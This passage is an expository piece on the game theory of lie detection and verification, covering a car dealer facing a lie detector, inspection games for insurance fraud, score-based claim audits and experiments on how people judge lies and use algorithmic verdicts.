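If the detector sometimes flags true statements, the dealer loses some sales, but the buyers may be no better off. With β = 0.25 and a false positive rate α of 5%, the dealer's best rule is to call 63% of the faulty cars "sound". False alarms stop the sale of 15 sound cars, and to keep the chance that a car sold is sound at 50%, the dealer has to sell 15 fewer faulty ones. Sales fall from 600 to 570. Buyers lose 15 good purchases and avoid 15 bad ones, so their accuracy is still 67%. Min and Ederer prove that this holds for any detector below the threshold, provided its false positive rate is low enough.

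The 90/30 detector has too many false alarms for that result to apply. According to a formula in Min and Ederer's appendix, the dealer does best by calling 63% of the sound cars "faulty" and only 6% of the faulty cars "sound". Buyers then buy every car except those called "faulty" without an alarm. Like an opposed sender, the dealer relies on false alarms, because buyers take an alarm on the word "faulty" as a sign that the car may be sound.

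With the detector, the dealer sells about 54% of the cars, down from 67% without it. Buyers are right 75% of the time, up from 67%, so the detector helps them. Overall, 25% of the descriptions are lies. The accuracy and lie rate are the same as for a fully opposed sender facing this detector with equal stakes.

### Finer grades and vaguer words

With three or more states, a committed sender can make even a perfect detector useless. Suppose a dealer has 300 cars worth nothing, 300 worth £4,000 and 300 worth £10,000. The dealer charges £8,000 for any car, and buyers will pay if they expect the car to be worth at least that much on average. Without a detector, the dealer's best plan is to group the 300 best cars with 150 of the £4,000 cars. The cars in this group are worth exactly £8,000 on average, so all 450 sell.

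The dealer can carry out the same plan by calling every car in that group "worthless" and every other car "worth £10,000". All 900 descriptions are lies. A flag on "worthless" means that the car is worth something, but buyers who know the rule knew that already, so the alarms add nothing, even if β is 1. Min and Ederer prove that a committed sender can always find a rule like this when there are at least three states and the receiver has two actions.

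No one advertises a £10,000 car as worthless, but vague language is more familiar and gets the same result. In the example with 300 sound and 600 faulty cars, the dealer could say "this car may or may not have faults" about all the sound cars and half of the faulty ones, and admit that the other half are faulty. The vague statement is true of every car, so the detector never flags it. Each vaguely described car again has a 50% chance of being sound, and buyers buy all 600. The dealer has told no lies, but the vague statement still deceives buyers of faulty cars in Sobel's sense.

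Any sender can use this escape if listeners accept vague answers. A buyer with a good lie detector should ask questions that have only precise answers, and should treat a refusal to give one as information. But requiring precision helps fully only when there are two states. The inverted labels show that with three states, a sender can hide as much with precise words as with vague ones.

Silence can serve the sender in the same way when the receiver is already inclined to say yes. If 75% of the cars were sound, buyers would buy any car without hearing a word, so the dealer would rather keep quiet. If a law made the dealer describe each car as "sound" or "faulty", the dealer could call every car "faulty" and still sell them all, as long as β was below two-thirds. Above that, so many of the lies would set off alarms that buyers would become suspicious of cars called "faulty" without an alarm,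 and the dealer would have to reveal some information about which cars are sound. With β at 0.9, buyers would be right 91% of the time, compared with 75% if the dealer could stay silent.

A weaker detector can be enough to hurt the sender when buyers can respond by degrees, for example by buying one car, a few or a whole fleet. Min and Ederer show that with such a range of actions and two states, even a very weak detector lowers the sender's payoff if the receiver starts out moderately convinced. If the receiver starts out nearly certain either way, a weak detector again has no effect on the sender's payoff.

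### Detection that makes senders honest

Other models reach much more hopeful conclusions. In Balbuzanov's game, even weak detection can support complete honesty. The sender in that game can't commit and, unlike the car dealer, wants the receiver to be roughly right.

For example, a department needs one, two or three new staff, and the finance director wants to approve exactly the right number. The head of the department wants 0.6 more than the true need, and the head's loss is the square of the gap between the number wanted and the number approved. A head who needs one person and says so gets one, for a loss of 0.36. If the head claims to need two and the director believes it, the loss falls to 0.16, so without a detector the head would exaggerate.

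Suppose the director has a detector and answers a flagged claim of "two" by approving three. A head who needs only one but claims two would then, if flagged, get 1.4 more than their ideal, for a loss of 1.96. Exaggerating is worse for this head than honesty once β is above 1/9, or about 11%. The director approves one person for a flagged claim of "three", which deters a head who needs two, and approves two for a flagged claim of "one". With these responses, every head tells the truth.

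The car dealer can't be deterred this way, because the dealer always wants the buyer to think the car is better. A faulty car also sells no worse when the dealer is caught lying than when the dealer admits the fault. The director can punish a head of department without fines if the head can be given too much.

The example also shows how fragile the honesty is. If everyone tells the truth, the director never sees an alarm, and so has no evidence about who would set one off. Approving three people after a flagged "two" makes sense only if the director believes the true need was three. A director who believed it was one would approve one, and the head would have nothing to lose by exaggerating. Balbuzanov proves that full honesty is a possible equilibrium, but people may reach a different one.

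A very good detector can even prevent full honesty. If needs could take any value, a head who needed 2.4 staff and wanted 3 could falsely claim to need two, expecting the detector to flag the lie and the receiver to approve three. The more reliable the detector, the more attractive this becomes. Balbuzanov finds that when senders have to make precise claims, full honesty is possible at β = 1 and in a middle range of β, but not between that range and 1. If senders may be vague, full honesty becomes possible for every large enough β. Vague language therefore helps a receiver whose interests partly match the sender's, but it lets the car dealer avoid the detector.

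*Communication with Detectable Deceit* (Dziuda and Salas, 2018) studies a sender much more like the dealer, one who always wants the receiver to think better of the state. It finds that detection reduces lying. Min and Ederer contrast this with their own result and point out that the sender in Dziuda and Salas's model can't commit. Shaver adds that in that model's equilibrium, some middling claims are always true.

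Private car sales illustrate the reason. Suppose equal numbers of sellers have cars worth nothing, £4,000 and £10,000, and buyers pay whatever they think a car is worth on average. None of the sellers can commit. When β is 0.25, everyone claims to have a £10,000 car. A car then sells for £5,200 if there is no alarm and £2,000 if there is one, since an alarm shows that the seller is lying and could have either of the cheaper cars. The owner of a £4,000 car expects £4,400 on average from lying, so they do better by lying.

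When β is 0.6, only sellers with worthless cars lie. They get £7,143 if the detector misses the lie and nothing if it catches it. A seller with a £4,000 car who told the same lie would expect only £2,857, because buyers would take an alarm to mean that the car was worthless. These sellers now tell the truth, and the share of all sellers who lie falls from two-thirds to one-third.

Middling sellers are honest because they would lose out if buyers confused them with the worst sellers, who have nothing to lose and lie whatever β is. A market with only sound and faulty cars has no middling sellers, so detection deters no one from lying.

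This example, too, depends on what buyers believe after unexpected events. The figures assume that buyers believe an unexpected claim and take an unexpected alarm to mean that the car is the worst it could be. Even then, for β between one-third and one-half, there is one equilibrium in which all the middling sellers lie and another in which they all tell the truth. According to Min and Ederer, Dziuda and Salas restricted beliefs and chose a special setting to leave only one informative equilibrium. Their finding that detection reduces lying is partly a result of those choices.

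Min and Ederer disagree with Dziuda and Salas mainly because the two papers differ on commitment, since the sender's interests are much the same in both. A committed dealer considers how the lying rate will affect buyers' beliefs, and can raise it exactly as far as the detector allows. Private sellers take those beliefs as given, and each considers only whether they would gain by lying. But removing commitment does not by itself make people honest. In the κ = 0 column above, buyers do better at β = 0.4 because owners of sound cars lie and get caught. Complete honesty, as in Balbuzanov's game, also requires the sender to share some of the receiver's interests.

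### Senders who don't know how much receivers will check

All these senders know β exactly, but a politician seldom knows which claims journalists will check, and a dealer may not know which customers have paid for a vehicle-history report. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026) studies a committed sender who knows only a range of possible checking rates and plans for the worst one.

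They find that this worry need not change the sender's rule. In their model, a check reveals the state and is equally likely after a true or a false message. For a sender who dislikes full disclosure, the worst case is always the highest checking rate in the range. The sender's messages matter only when no check takes place, so the best rule is the same as if nobody ever checked. If the sender thinks that receivers might check everything, every rule looks equally bad, so honesty leaves the sender no worse off.

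Such checks help the buyer much more than a lie detector does. If a check revealed the condition of a quarter of the 900 cars, the dealer would still call half of the faulty cars "sound", and buyers would be right 75% of the time. With a lie detector that catches a quarter of lies, the dealer would lie more, and buyers would be right only 67% of the time. Min and Ederer also find that a sender can offset lie detection but not checks that reveal the true state.

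Uncertainty does matter when the receiver has a lie detector. Suppose the dealer must fix a rule knowing only that the detector will catch either none of the lies or a quarter of them, while the buyers know which. A dealer who prepares for the better detector will lie about 400 faulty cars. If the detector then catches nothing, only 43% of the cars called "sound" are sound, and nobody buys. A cautious dealer will therefore lie about only 300, which guarantees sales of at least 525 cars, the most any rule can guarantee. If the detector catches a quarter of these lies, buyers are right 75% of the time, the same as with a check of the state. A receiver facing a cautious sender can therefore gain from a weak detector by keeping its quality secret.

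### Telling which case applies

A receiver can first ask whether the sender chose a rule before knowing the facts, and whether anything keeps the sender to it. An insurer's customer who makes one claim in ten years has no rule to commit to, while a rating agency with published criteria and thousands of past ratings comes much closer to being committed to one. Without a contract, a long record may be enough to keep the sender to a rule. Lin and Liu's *Credible Persuasion* (2022) treats a rule as credible if the sender can't gain by secretly switching messages between cases while keeping the total number of each message the same.

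The dealer's rule passes this test when β is 0.25. Suppose the dealer swaps the labels of a sound car called "sound" and a faulty car called "faulty". Before the swap, only the sound car sells. After it, the sound car sells if the detector catches the lie about it (25%), and the faulty car sells if the detector misses that lie (75%), so the expected number of sales is still one. Buyers who can see how many cars the dealer calls "sound" can therefore expect the dealer to follow the rule.

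At β = 0.75 the rule fails. The dealer is supposed to call 160 sound cars and 40 faulty ones "faulty", but could secretly use all 200 of those labels on faulty cars. If buyers kept behaving as before, sales would rise from 480 to 600. Buyers would notice only if they counted the alarms as well as the labels. This is another reason to doubt that real dealers lie about sound cars, though the simpler kind of offsetting is still worth taking seriously.

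A sender who can't commit in advance can sometimes do as well as one who can. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) considers a sender who knows the state and can make only true statements, which may be vague. The committed sender's outcome is still an equilibrium if, in every state, it gives the sender at least as much as full disclosure would. Suppose all the sound cars and exactly half of the faulty ones have a full service history. A dealer who truthfully mentions the history can sell those 600 cars, but would have to lie to claim one for the other 300. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender can run several tests and choose which result to disclose. The receiver allows for this selection, but the sender can still bring about the same beliefs as a committed one. Buyers should therefore consider who chose the facts they are shown, as well as whether those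 facts are true.

The receiver can often judge whether interests overlap by asking whether the sender would be unhappy if the receiver believed the strongest possible claim. A patient who exaggerates pain to see a doctor sooner still doesn't want an unnecessary operation, but a dealer is content with any belief that leads to a sale. The strength of the sender's motive may be harder to judge. In an extension of their model, Bertomeu and Cheynel let only the sender know how much a higher price is worth, and find that this makes reports noisier, especially when the price responds strongly to them.

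Comparing data from before and after a change of detector can also help show whether the dealer is offsetting. If so, the share of lies among unflagged claims stays the same when the detector improves, because the dealer lies more until the share is back to the most that buyers will tolerate. In the car example it is 50% whether β is 0 or 0.25. If the dealer's lying rate had stayed fixed, the share would have fallen to 43%, and if the better detector had deterred some lies, it would have fallen further. To distinguish 50% from 43% reliably, buyers would need to find out the true condition of about 760 unflagged cars from before the change and another 760 from after it. Counting alarms is a poor substitute because a rise could come from the better detector, more lies, or both.

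## Deciding when to pay for a check

A receiver who is unsure about a message can verify it instead of believing or disbelieving it, as the payments clerk does by ringing the supplier. Checks take time or money, so the receiver has to decide which messages to check. A sender who expects a check may also decide not to lie.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims of £1,000 each for stolen bicycles. Paying a false claim costs the insurer L = £1,000, and refusing an honest one costs it C = £200 in complaints and lost customers. A check costs c = £20. It exposes a false claim with probability v = 0.8 and never flags an honest one.

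If a share ℓ of claims is false, a check saves vℓL on average, so checking a claim is better than paying it straight away when

ℓ > c/(vL)

which is 2.5% here. Checking is also better than refusing the claim as long as ℓ is below 45%. An insurer that couldn't check would pay every claim if ℓ was below 17% and refuse every claim if it was above.

With the 90/30 detector, the insurer applies the same rule to the probability that a claim is false, given whether the detector flagged it. That probability exceeds 2.5% for a flagged claim when ℓ is above 0.85%, and for an unflagged claim when ℓ is above 15.2%. Between those two rates, the insurer should check flagged claims and pay unflagged ones without a check.

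### The inspection game

Claimants may respond to the checks. A false claim earns the claimant g = £1,000 if it succeeds. If the insurer exposes it, the claimant gets nothing and pays a penalty of f = £4,000. When the insurer checks a share x of claims, a false claim earns on average

g − xv(g + f)

and this falls to zero when

x = g/(v(g + f))

or 25%. If the insurer checked less often, everyone willing to cheat would do so, and it would want to check every claim. If it checked more often, nobody would cheat, and it would want to stop checking.

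In equilibrium, the insurer therefore checks 25% of claims at random. It will do this only if checking a claim costs the same on average as paying it unchecked, so the lying rate has to be c/(vL), or 2.5%. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) derives the equivalent rates for a firm whose analysts search computer logs for intruders.

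Of the 1,000 claims, 25 are then false. The insurer spends £5,000 on 250 checks and exposes five false claims, which saves £5,000. The checks save only as much as they cost, but without them everyone willing to cheat would do so.

The base rate therefore depends partly on what the receiver does. If a check cost £10 instead of £20, the lying rate would fall to 1.25%. If the insurer stopped checking because 2.5% seemed too low to matter, the rate would rise as soon as claimants noticed. Attracting more honest customers would lower the rate only if it left fewer than 2.5% of claimants willing to cheat. Otherwise, the remaining potential cheats would each cheat more often, and the rate would stay the same.

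The insurer does much better if it can commit to its checking rate. If it committed to checking 25% of claims, or in practice slightly more, nobody would gain by cheating. Its total cost would be £5,000, all for checks, compared with £25,000 in the equilibrium without commitment, where it also pays 20 false claims. But this promise is hard to keep, because the checks would never find a false claim, so each one would look like a waste of £20.

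### Whether heavier penalties reduce lying

The penalty f does not appear in the formula for the lying rate, so heavier penalties leave lying unchanged and reduce checking instead. This is the inspection game's best-known prediction. The table shows how the penalty affects the insurer's 1,000 claims.

| Penalty | Claims checked | False claims without commitment | Insurer's cost without commitment | Insurer's cost with commitment |
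|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,500 | 50% | 2.5% | £25,000 | £10,000 |
| £4,000 | 25% | 2.5% | £25,000 | £5,000 |
| £9,000 | 12.5% | 2.5% | £25,000 | £2,500 |

If the insurer can't commit, it responds to a heavier penalty by checking less, and claimants cheat as often as before. If it can commit, nobody cheats at any of these penalties, and a heavier one saves the insurer money.

The prediction depends on the insurer being able to change how many claims it checks. Suppose it has the staff to check only 20% of them. With a penalty of £4,000, a false claim still earns £200 on average, so everyone willing to cheat does so. With a penalty of £9,000, a false claim loses £600 on average, and cheating stops. Many tax offices and fraud teams have fixed budgets, so heavier penalties should reduce lying to them in the short run.

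If the penalty is below £250, a false claim pays even when the insurer checks every claim, so raising the penalty above that level can greatly reduce lying. If the insurer kept the £4,000 penalty, exposing a false claim would be worth £5,000 to it instead of £1,000, and the lying rate would settle at 0.5%. Heavier penalties would then reduce lying even without commitment, because the insurer would have more reason to check.

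### Letting alarms choose the checks

Random checks fall mostly on honest messages. A receiver can instead check only messages that a detector has flagged, as when experts review flagged outputs from an AI model. To deter lying, the insurer needs to check 25% of false claims. With the 90/30 detector, it can check 28% of flagged claims, since 28% of 90% is about 25%. If nobody lies, the detector flags 30% of claims, so the insurer makes 83 checks per 1,000 claims instead of 250. This threefold reduction matches the alarm's likelihood ratio, which is 90% divided by 30%.

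The detector also reduces lying when the insurer can't commit. The insurer is now equally willing to check a flagged claim or not, which requires 2.5% of flagged claims to be false. That happens when 0.85% of all claims are false, so the insurer's total cost falls from £25,000 to about £8,500.

But the same detector can do harm if the penalty is too light. If the penalty is £300, false claims stop being profitable only when the insurer checks 96% of them. The detector flags only 90% of false claims, so the insurer would have to check every flagged claim and about six in ten of the others. It will check unflagged claims only if at least 2.5% of them are false. Because the detector misses only 10% of false claims, the unflagged group reaches that level only when 15.2% of all claims are false. If enough claimants are willing to cheat, the share of false claims rises to 15.2%.

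| Penalty and choice of checks | False claims without commitment | Insurer's cost without commitment | Insurer's cost with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000, random | 2.5% | £25,000 | £5,000 |
| £4,000, alarm-led | 0.85% | £8,500 | £1,700 |
| £300, random | 2.5% | £25,000 | £19,200 |
| £300, alarm-led | 15.2% | £50,400 | £14,600 |

In the last row, the detector doubles the insurer's cost if the insurer can't commit to checks in advance. If the insurer can commit, the detector still saves money, because the insurer can promise to check unflagged claims even when it expects to find nothing.

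In *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005) found this pattern in a model of intrusion-detection software. For most combinations of costs and penalties, the software reduces the firm's losses or leaves them unchanged, but for some it encourages hacking and leaves the firm worse off. The software is worth having only if it detects more than a critical share of intrusions, which depends on what hackers gain and what they risk. In the insurance example, this critical rate is 25% when the penalty is £4,000 and 96% when it is £300.

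The 2005 paper concludes that the software's value comes from deterrence rather than from detection itself. At each penalty in the insurance example, the insurer catches the same share of false claims with or without the detector, because that share has to be just enough to make cheating unprofitable. With the heavier penalty, the detector helps because it lets the insurer maintain that share at a lower lying rate.

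According to the paper, the software never makes a firm worse off if the firm sets it up optimally, because the firm can always have it flag everything, which is the same as not having it. The insurer with the £300 penalty could lower the alarm threshold until the software flagged 97% of false claims and, say, 79% of honest ones. This barely distinguishes the two, but it would bring the lying rate down to 2.0% and the total cost to about £20,500.

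Cavusoglu and colleagues find that once a detector is above the critical rate, reducing false alarms adds more value than catching more intruders. With the £4,000 penalty, cutting the 90/30 detector's false positive rate to 20% would reduce the insurer's cost from £8,500 to £5,700, while raising its true positive rate to 100% would reduce the cost only to £7,600. But a detector below the critical rate needs a higher true positive rate to get above it.

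These results come from theory alone. The model assumes that hackers know how often the firm checks, and that an alarm doesn't make the check after it cheaper. In practice, an alarm that pointed the analyst to the suspicious log entries would make the software more valuable.

### Auditing insurance claims by score

In *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) applied similar reasoning to theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer. They identified 13 red flags that were more common in fraudulent claims than in honest claims. Each flag is either present or absent, which gives 8,192 possible combinations. They ranked the combinations by likelihood ratio and proved that the best policy is to audit every claim above some point in the ranking and pay the rest.

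Earlier theorists recommended random audits, while insurers tend to follow fixed rules about which claims to investigate. Dionne and colleagues reconcile the two. If claimants can't control which flags their claim will raise, a fixed rule looks random to them, because someone planning a fraud knows only the chance that the claim will fall above the cut-off for investigation.

At this insurer the average claim was €1,284, an audit cost €280, and an estimated 8% of claims were fraudulent. With the best cut-off, investigators audit 9.23% of claims, including 67% of the fraudulent ones and 4% of the honest ones. Of the audited claims, 57.8% are fraudulent. On about 500,000 claims, the insurer would save €21 million, or 41% of what fraud was costing it.

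Random audits could not have achieved this by detection alone. Only 8% of them would find fraud, so each would cost €280 and save about €103 on average. The insurer would lose about €8 million on the same number of random audits unless they deterred enough fraud to make up the difference.

The €21 million saving was calculated, not measured in a trial. Dionne and colleagues counted suspected frauds as real ones and assumed that an audit always establishes the truth. They also treated the red flags as conditionally independent, which could exaggerate the evidence. But they couldn't observe how claimants would respond to more audits, so they assumed no deterrence in their main estimate. Any deterrence would increase the saving.

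Deterrence also changes which claims are worth auditing. An insurer that only wants to recover money would audit a claim when the chance of fraud is above 280/1,284, or about 22%. Dionne and colleagues show that the best policy can include audits that lose money on average, because they discourage others from cheating. They conclude that an insurer shouldn't run its fraud unit as a profit centre, since the unit would then drop those audits.

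A fixed bonus for each fraud caught would cause a similar problem. Investigators would concentrate on the groups of customers where audits succeed most often and neglect the others. Under the best policy in the calibration, the insurer audits 6.4% of claims from a group with a fraud rate of 5.8%, and 62% of those audits succeed. In another group, with a fraud rate of 10%, it audits 15.8% of claims, and 70% of those audits succeed. To keep investigators working on both groups, the insurer would have to pay a larger bonus for catching a fraud in the first group.

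### Checking messages that raise no alarm

Under the red-flag policy, the insurer never audits claims that score below the cut-off. That is reasonable if claimants can't predict the score, but some can. A fraudster who knew that a claim would raise no flag could submit it without risk. To deter such a person, the insurer in the bicycle example would have to check 25% of unflagged claims, however good its detector was at catching other fraudsters.

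Dionne and colleagues consider fraudsters who can suppress some of the flags. They find that the insurer should still audit by score but recalculate the likelihood ratios to allow for suppression. Suppose a flag normally appears in 40% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones. If half of fraudsters can suppress it, it still appears in 20% of fraudulent claims and is worth using. If three-quarters can, it appears in 10% of both kinds of claim and can't help tell them apart.

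Checking some unflagged messages also shows the receiver what the detector misses. An insurer that investigates only flagged claims learns how many of its alarms are false but can't tell how many fraudulent claims it has paid. The European insurer's staff had referred 857 claims to the fraud unit, which classed 673 as established or suspected fraud. When Dionne and colleagues drew about 1,000 claims at random from those that nobody had suspected, 55 contained signs of fraud. The insurer had hundreds of thousands of unsuspected claims, so it probably paid far more fraudulent claims than its investigators saw.

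A small random sample is enough for this purpose. If an insurer checks 300 unflagged claims and finds no fraud, it can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of such claims contain fraud that its checks would expose. At £20 a check, this costs £6,000. The sample should be random because investigators who choose for themselves tend to pick claims that look suspicious.

### Checks that reveal only whether a claim is true

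Unlike the insurer, many receivers can't fine a liar and can only think less of them. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, ask whether this is enough. The sender in their model always wants the receiver to think as highly of them as possible and can't commit to a rule. The receiver can pay to learn whether a claim is true, but if it is false, the check doesn't reveal the truth.

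For example, an employer wants to estimate a job applicant's ability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Applicants above 50 truthfully say they are in the top half, and those below 25 falsely say the same. Those between 25 and 50 admit they are not. The employer checks 40% of the claims to be in the top half and none of the others.

| Claim and check | Employer's estimate of ability |
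|---|---|
| Top half, confirmed | 75 |
| Top half, not checked | 54 |
| Between 25 and 50, not checked | 37.5 |
| Top half, exposed as a lie | 12.5 |

An applicant whose ability is 40 could claim to be in the top half. The employer would estimate the applicant's ability at 54 without checking, but at 12.5 after exposing the lie, because it would assume the applicant was one of the weakest. The average estimate is 37.5, the same as for the modest claim, so applicants in the middle have no reason to lie even though the employer can't fine them.

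When ability is evenly distributed, the best equilibrium for the employer has a similar shape. Strong applicants state their exact ability, the weakest copy them, and the employer checks these precise claims at random. Applicants in between make a vague claim, which the employer never checks because their abilities are too similar for a check to be worth the money. If a check costs the employer as much as an error of 10 points, the middle group covers 20 points of the scale, and only applicants with ability below 10 lie.

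In the best equilibrium of Sadakane and Tam's model, as in the inspection game, the value of what a check reveals exactly equals its cost. The employer's whole gain comes from deterrence, and an employer who starts out too trusting gains nothing. At the checking cost used for the table, no equilibrium with checks exists if the average applicant's ability is above about 90, because liars must then be too rare for checking to be worthwhile.

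The employer would do worse with a check that revealed the applicant's true ability than with one that revealed only whether the applicant lied, even at the same price. A caught liar would be rated accurately, which is no worse than being rated after an honest claim, so everyone would exaggerate and the employer would learn nothing from the claims. The employer would then have to check everyone or no one. If a check costs as much as a 10-point error, the employer's average loss, including checks, is 100 squared points when checks reveal ability, 87 when they reveal only lies, and 833 with no checks.

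This reverses the ranking for the committed car dealer, who could offset a free lie detector but not checks of the cars themselves. The job applicants can't commit, and those in the middle have something to lose by lying, as the private sellers of middling cars do.

In Shaver's model, where only the receiver knows how much a check will cost, even modest claims are not safe from a check. With rare exceptions, liars copy every claim that honest senders make, and the receiver sometimes checks each of them. The conclusions differ because Shaver assumes that receivers believe an unexpected claim. An applicant with an ability of 45 could then drop the vague claim, say "45" and be believed, so the middle group would no longer share one vague claim. Sadakane and Tam prevent this by assuming that the employer takes anyone who makes an unexpected claim for the weakest applicant.

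Whether vague claims go unchecked also depends on how ability is distributed. Sadakane and Tam give an example in which 80% of senders are worthless and the rest are either good or excellent. The receiver does best when good and excellent senders make the same vague claim, "good or excellent", and the receiver checks everyone who makes it. If only excellent senders made a claim worth checking, good senders would get no credit. A product standard that covers a wide range of quality can work the same way.

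Lying continues in Shaver's model even when checks are almost free, because the worst senders, like the sellers of worthless cars, have nothing to lose. Also, if they stopped lying, receivers would stop checking, which would make lying profitable again. Receivers who can check cheaply get information worth more than they pay for it, so receivers gain from the checks themselves, unlike in Sadakane and Tam's model.

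### When cheaper checks leave receivers worse informed

In the inspection game, cheaper checks reduce lying and benefit the receiver. But a sender can also respond to them by saying less. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) studies a sender who pays to produce public evidence and cannot falsify it. Receivers see the evidence and then decide whether to pay for a check that reveals the truth.

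Suppose a new device has a 20% chance of working well, and customers will buy it if they think the chance is at least 50%. The manufacturer can pay for a public test, which has a 60% chance of showing that the device doesn't work and otherwise raises the chance that it works to 50%. Customers can then pay for a check of their own, at a cost that is spread evenly across customers from zero to 83% of the loss from a wrong decision. If the test raises the chance to 50%, 60% of customers pay for a check and the others buy straight away.

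Suppose the cost of the most expensive check falls from 83% of that loss to 50%. After good news, every customer would check, so the test would no longer bring in sales from customers who simply trusted it, and the manufacturer stops paying for it. Customers are left with the original 20% chance, at which 40% of them check and the rest don't buy. The table follows from Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas.

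| | Expensive checks | Cheaper checks |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who check | 24% | 40% |
| Customers who decide wrongly | 8% | 12% |
| Customers who buy | 28% | 8% |

Customers check more often but make more mistakes, because their checks don't make up for the missing test. They spend less on checks in total, but the savings don't outweigh the harm from the extra mistakes. The manufacturer is worse off too.

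This happens only when the public test is moderately expensive and the price of checks falls far enough. If the test were cheap, the manufacturer could respond to cheaper checks by making it more informative, so that checks would contradict its good news less often. Lukyanov and Safaryan note that Matysková and Montes (2023) found no such harm in a similar setting with two states and two actions, where the sender's information was free and receivers could choose how much to learn. A regulator who wants to make checking cheaper should therefore find out what sellers currently pay to publish, and whether they would keep publishing if checks were cheaper. The number of checks would be a misleading measure of success, since in this example it rises by two-thirds while customers' decisions get worse.

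## How people use lie detectors and warnings

Few clerks or investigators calculate likelihood ratios. Many rely only on their own impression of the speaker, and those who have a detector must decide for themselves how far to trust it. In experiments, people spot lies only slightly better than chance, and they often overrule machines that do better.

### Judging without a detector

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 short statements by strangers, and half of the statements were lies. On average, people were right 54% of the time. No group averaged more than 73%.

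People recognised 61% of truths but only 48% of lies, because they believed more statements than they doubted. The average person is therefore a conservative detector, with a β of about 48% and an α of about 39%. When such a person judges a statement to be a lie, the odds of a lie are multiplied by only 1.2, compared with 3 for an alarm from the 90/30 detector. At a lying rate of 5%, that person's judgement raises the chance of a lie to 6%.

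Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths. Bond and DePaulo concluded that groups differ mainly in how suspicious they are, and much less in how well they tell lies from truths. In signal-detection terms, the groups have similarly poor ROC curves but different alarm thresholds.

People might do badly at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because the signs liars give are weak. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations in four meta-analyses and concluded that the main problem was weak signs. If so, teaching people what to look for will not help them much.

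### Accuracy and the share of honest messages

Nearly 90% of the groups in Bond and DePaulo's analysis judged equal numbers of lies and truths, which is unlike most of life. The Park–Levine model predicts what would happen with other proportions. The communication researcher Timothy Levine credits the idea behind it to Hee Sun Park, then a master's student. If h is the share of messages that are honest,

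accuracy = h × (accuracy on truths) + (1 − h) × (accuracy on lies)

This is a straight line in h. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, a person who hears 75% honest messages should be right 0.75 × 61% + 0.25 × 48% ≈ 58% of the time. The table compares this with the accuracy of a person who ignores the speaker and always guesses the more common kind of message.

| Share of messages that are honest | Accuracy in the Park–Levine model | Accuracy of always guessing the more common kind |
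|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 75% | 58% | 75% |
| 95% | 61% | 95% |

The person in the middle column gets better results as honesty becomes more common, but is no better at spotting lies. When 95% of messages are honest, that person would do far better by believing everyone. By Bayes' rule, if both errors are equally bad, the average person's verdict is worth using only when between 45% and 54% of messages are lies. Most of the experiments fall within that range. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, taking into account the effects of this roughly even split between lies and truths.

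The calculation treats every verdict of "lie" as equally strong, which is unfair to people who have good reason to be suspicious. Someone who catches a speaker in a contradiction has much better evidence than someone who dislikes the speaker's manner.

Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the model in three experiments with 568 people, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. In each experiment, overall accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched. This happens whenever accuracy on honest messages and accuracy on lies both stay constant, so the results suggest that people did not adjust to the share of lies. The experiments don't explain why people lean towards belief.

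*Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* defends the model against interpersonal deception theory, which holds that people sense whether others are being truthful. The two sides also disagree about whether taking part in a conversation changes the effect of the base rate. Results were similar for participants and watchers, which favours Park and Levine on this point.

### Why people lean towards belief

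According to Levine's *truth-default theory*, people assume a statement is true unless something, such as a contradiction, makes them suspicious. This assumption is usually correct, because most statements are true. In Chris Street's *adaptive account*, people have no such default. When a speaker gives them few clues, they guess from what they know about the situation, and in most situations people are honest.

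Both accounts predict that people will believe most of what they hear in everyday life. They differ more clearly when people expect lies and have no useful information about the speaker. Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, created this situation with an invented trivia game. They told 80 participants that some players had cheated and that every player had denied it. The participants first learned how often players showing each of four signs, such as a higher-pitched voice, told the truth. Some signs were good evidence of truth or of lying, and others were evidence of neither.

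The researchers then told half of the participants that the game was easy, so most denials were true, and the other half that it was hard, so most were lies. When the sign was uninformative, participants who thought the game was easy believed 67% of players, and those who thought it was hard believed 41%. This difference shrank as the signs became more informative. Bayes' rule implies the same pattern, since prior beliefs matter most when the evidence is weak.

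The participants didn't fully follow the rule. Those in the "hard" group estimated that about 59% of players had lied. With a worthless sign, someone who believed this would be right most often by calling every player a liar, but on average the group called only 59% of players liars.

The bias towards disbelief is hard to explain with a theory in which belief is the default, though a defender of that theory could reply that hearing about widespread cheating makes people suspicious. The decline in the background information's effect is better evidence for the adaptive account, which predicted it. But the participants read descriptions of signs on a screen and never met a speaker, so they may have weighed the evidence more deliberately than people do in conversation.

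### When a machine gives the verdict

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) studied how people use a lie detector's results. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, then used the statements to train an algorithm that was right 67% of the time. It flagged 81% of the lies but also 47% of the true statements. Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each, knowing that half were lies. They earned 50p for a correct answer, and an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

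Judges who had no algorithm accused only 19% of the writers of lying. Accusing so few wasn't necessarily a mistake, because if half of the statements are lies and a judge can't tell which, the judge will be right 50% of the time on average, no matter how many writers they accuse.

A second group could buy the algorithm's verdict for 5p, and 31% did. These buyers accepted 94% of its "truth" verdicts and 85% of its "lie" verdicts. A third group saw the verdict whether they wanted it or not. They accepted 87% of "truth" verdicts but only 40% of "lie" verdicts.

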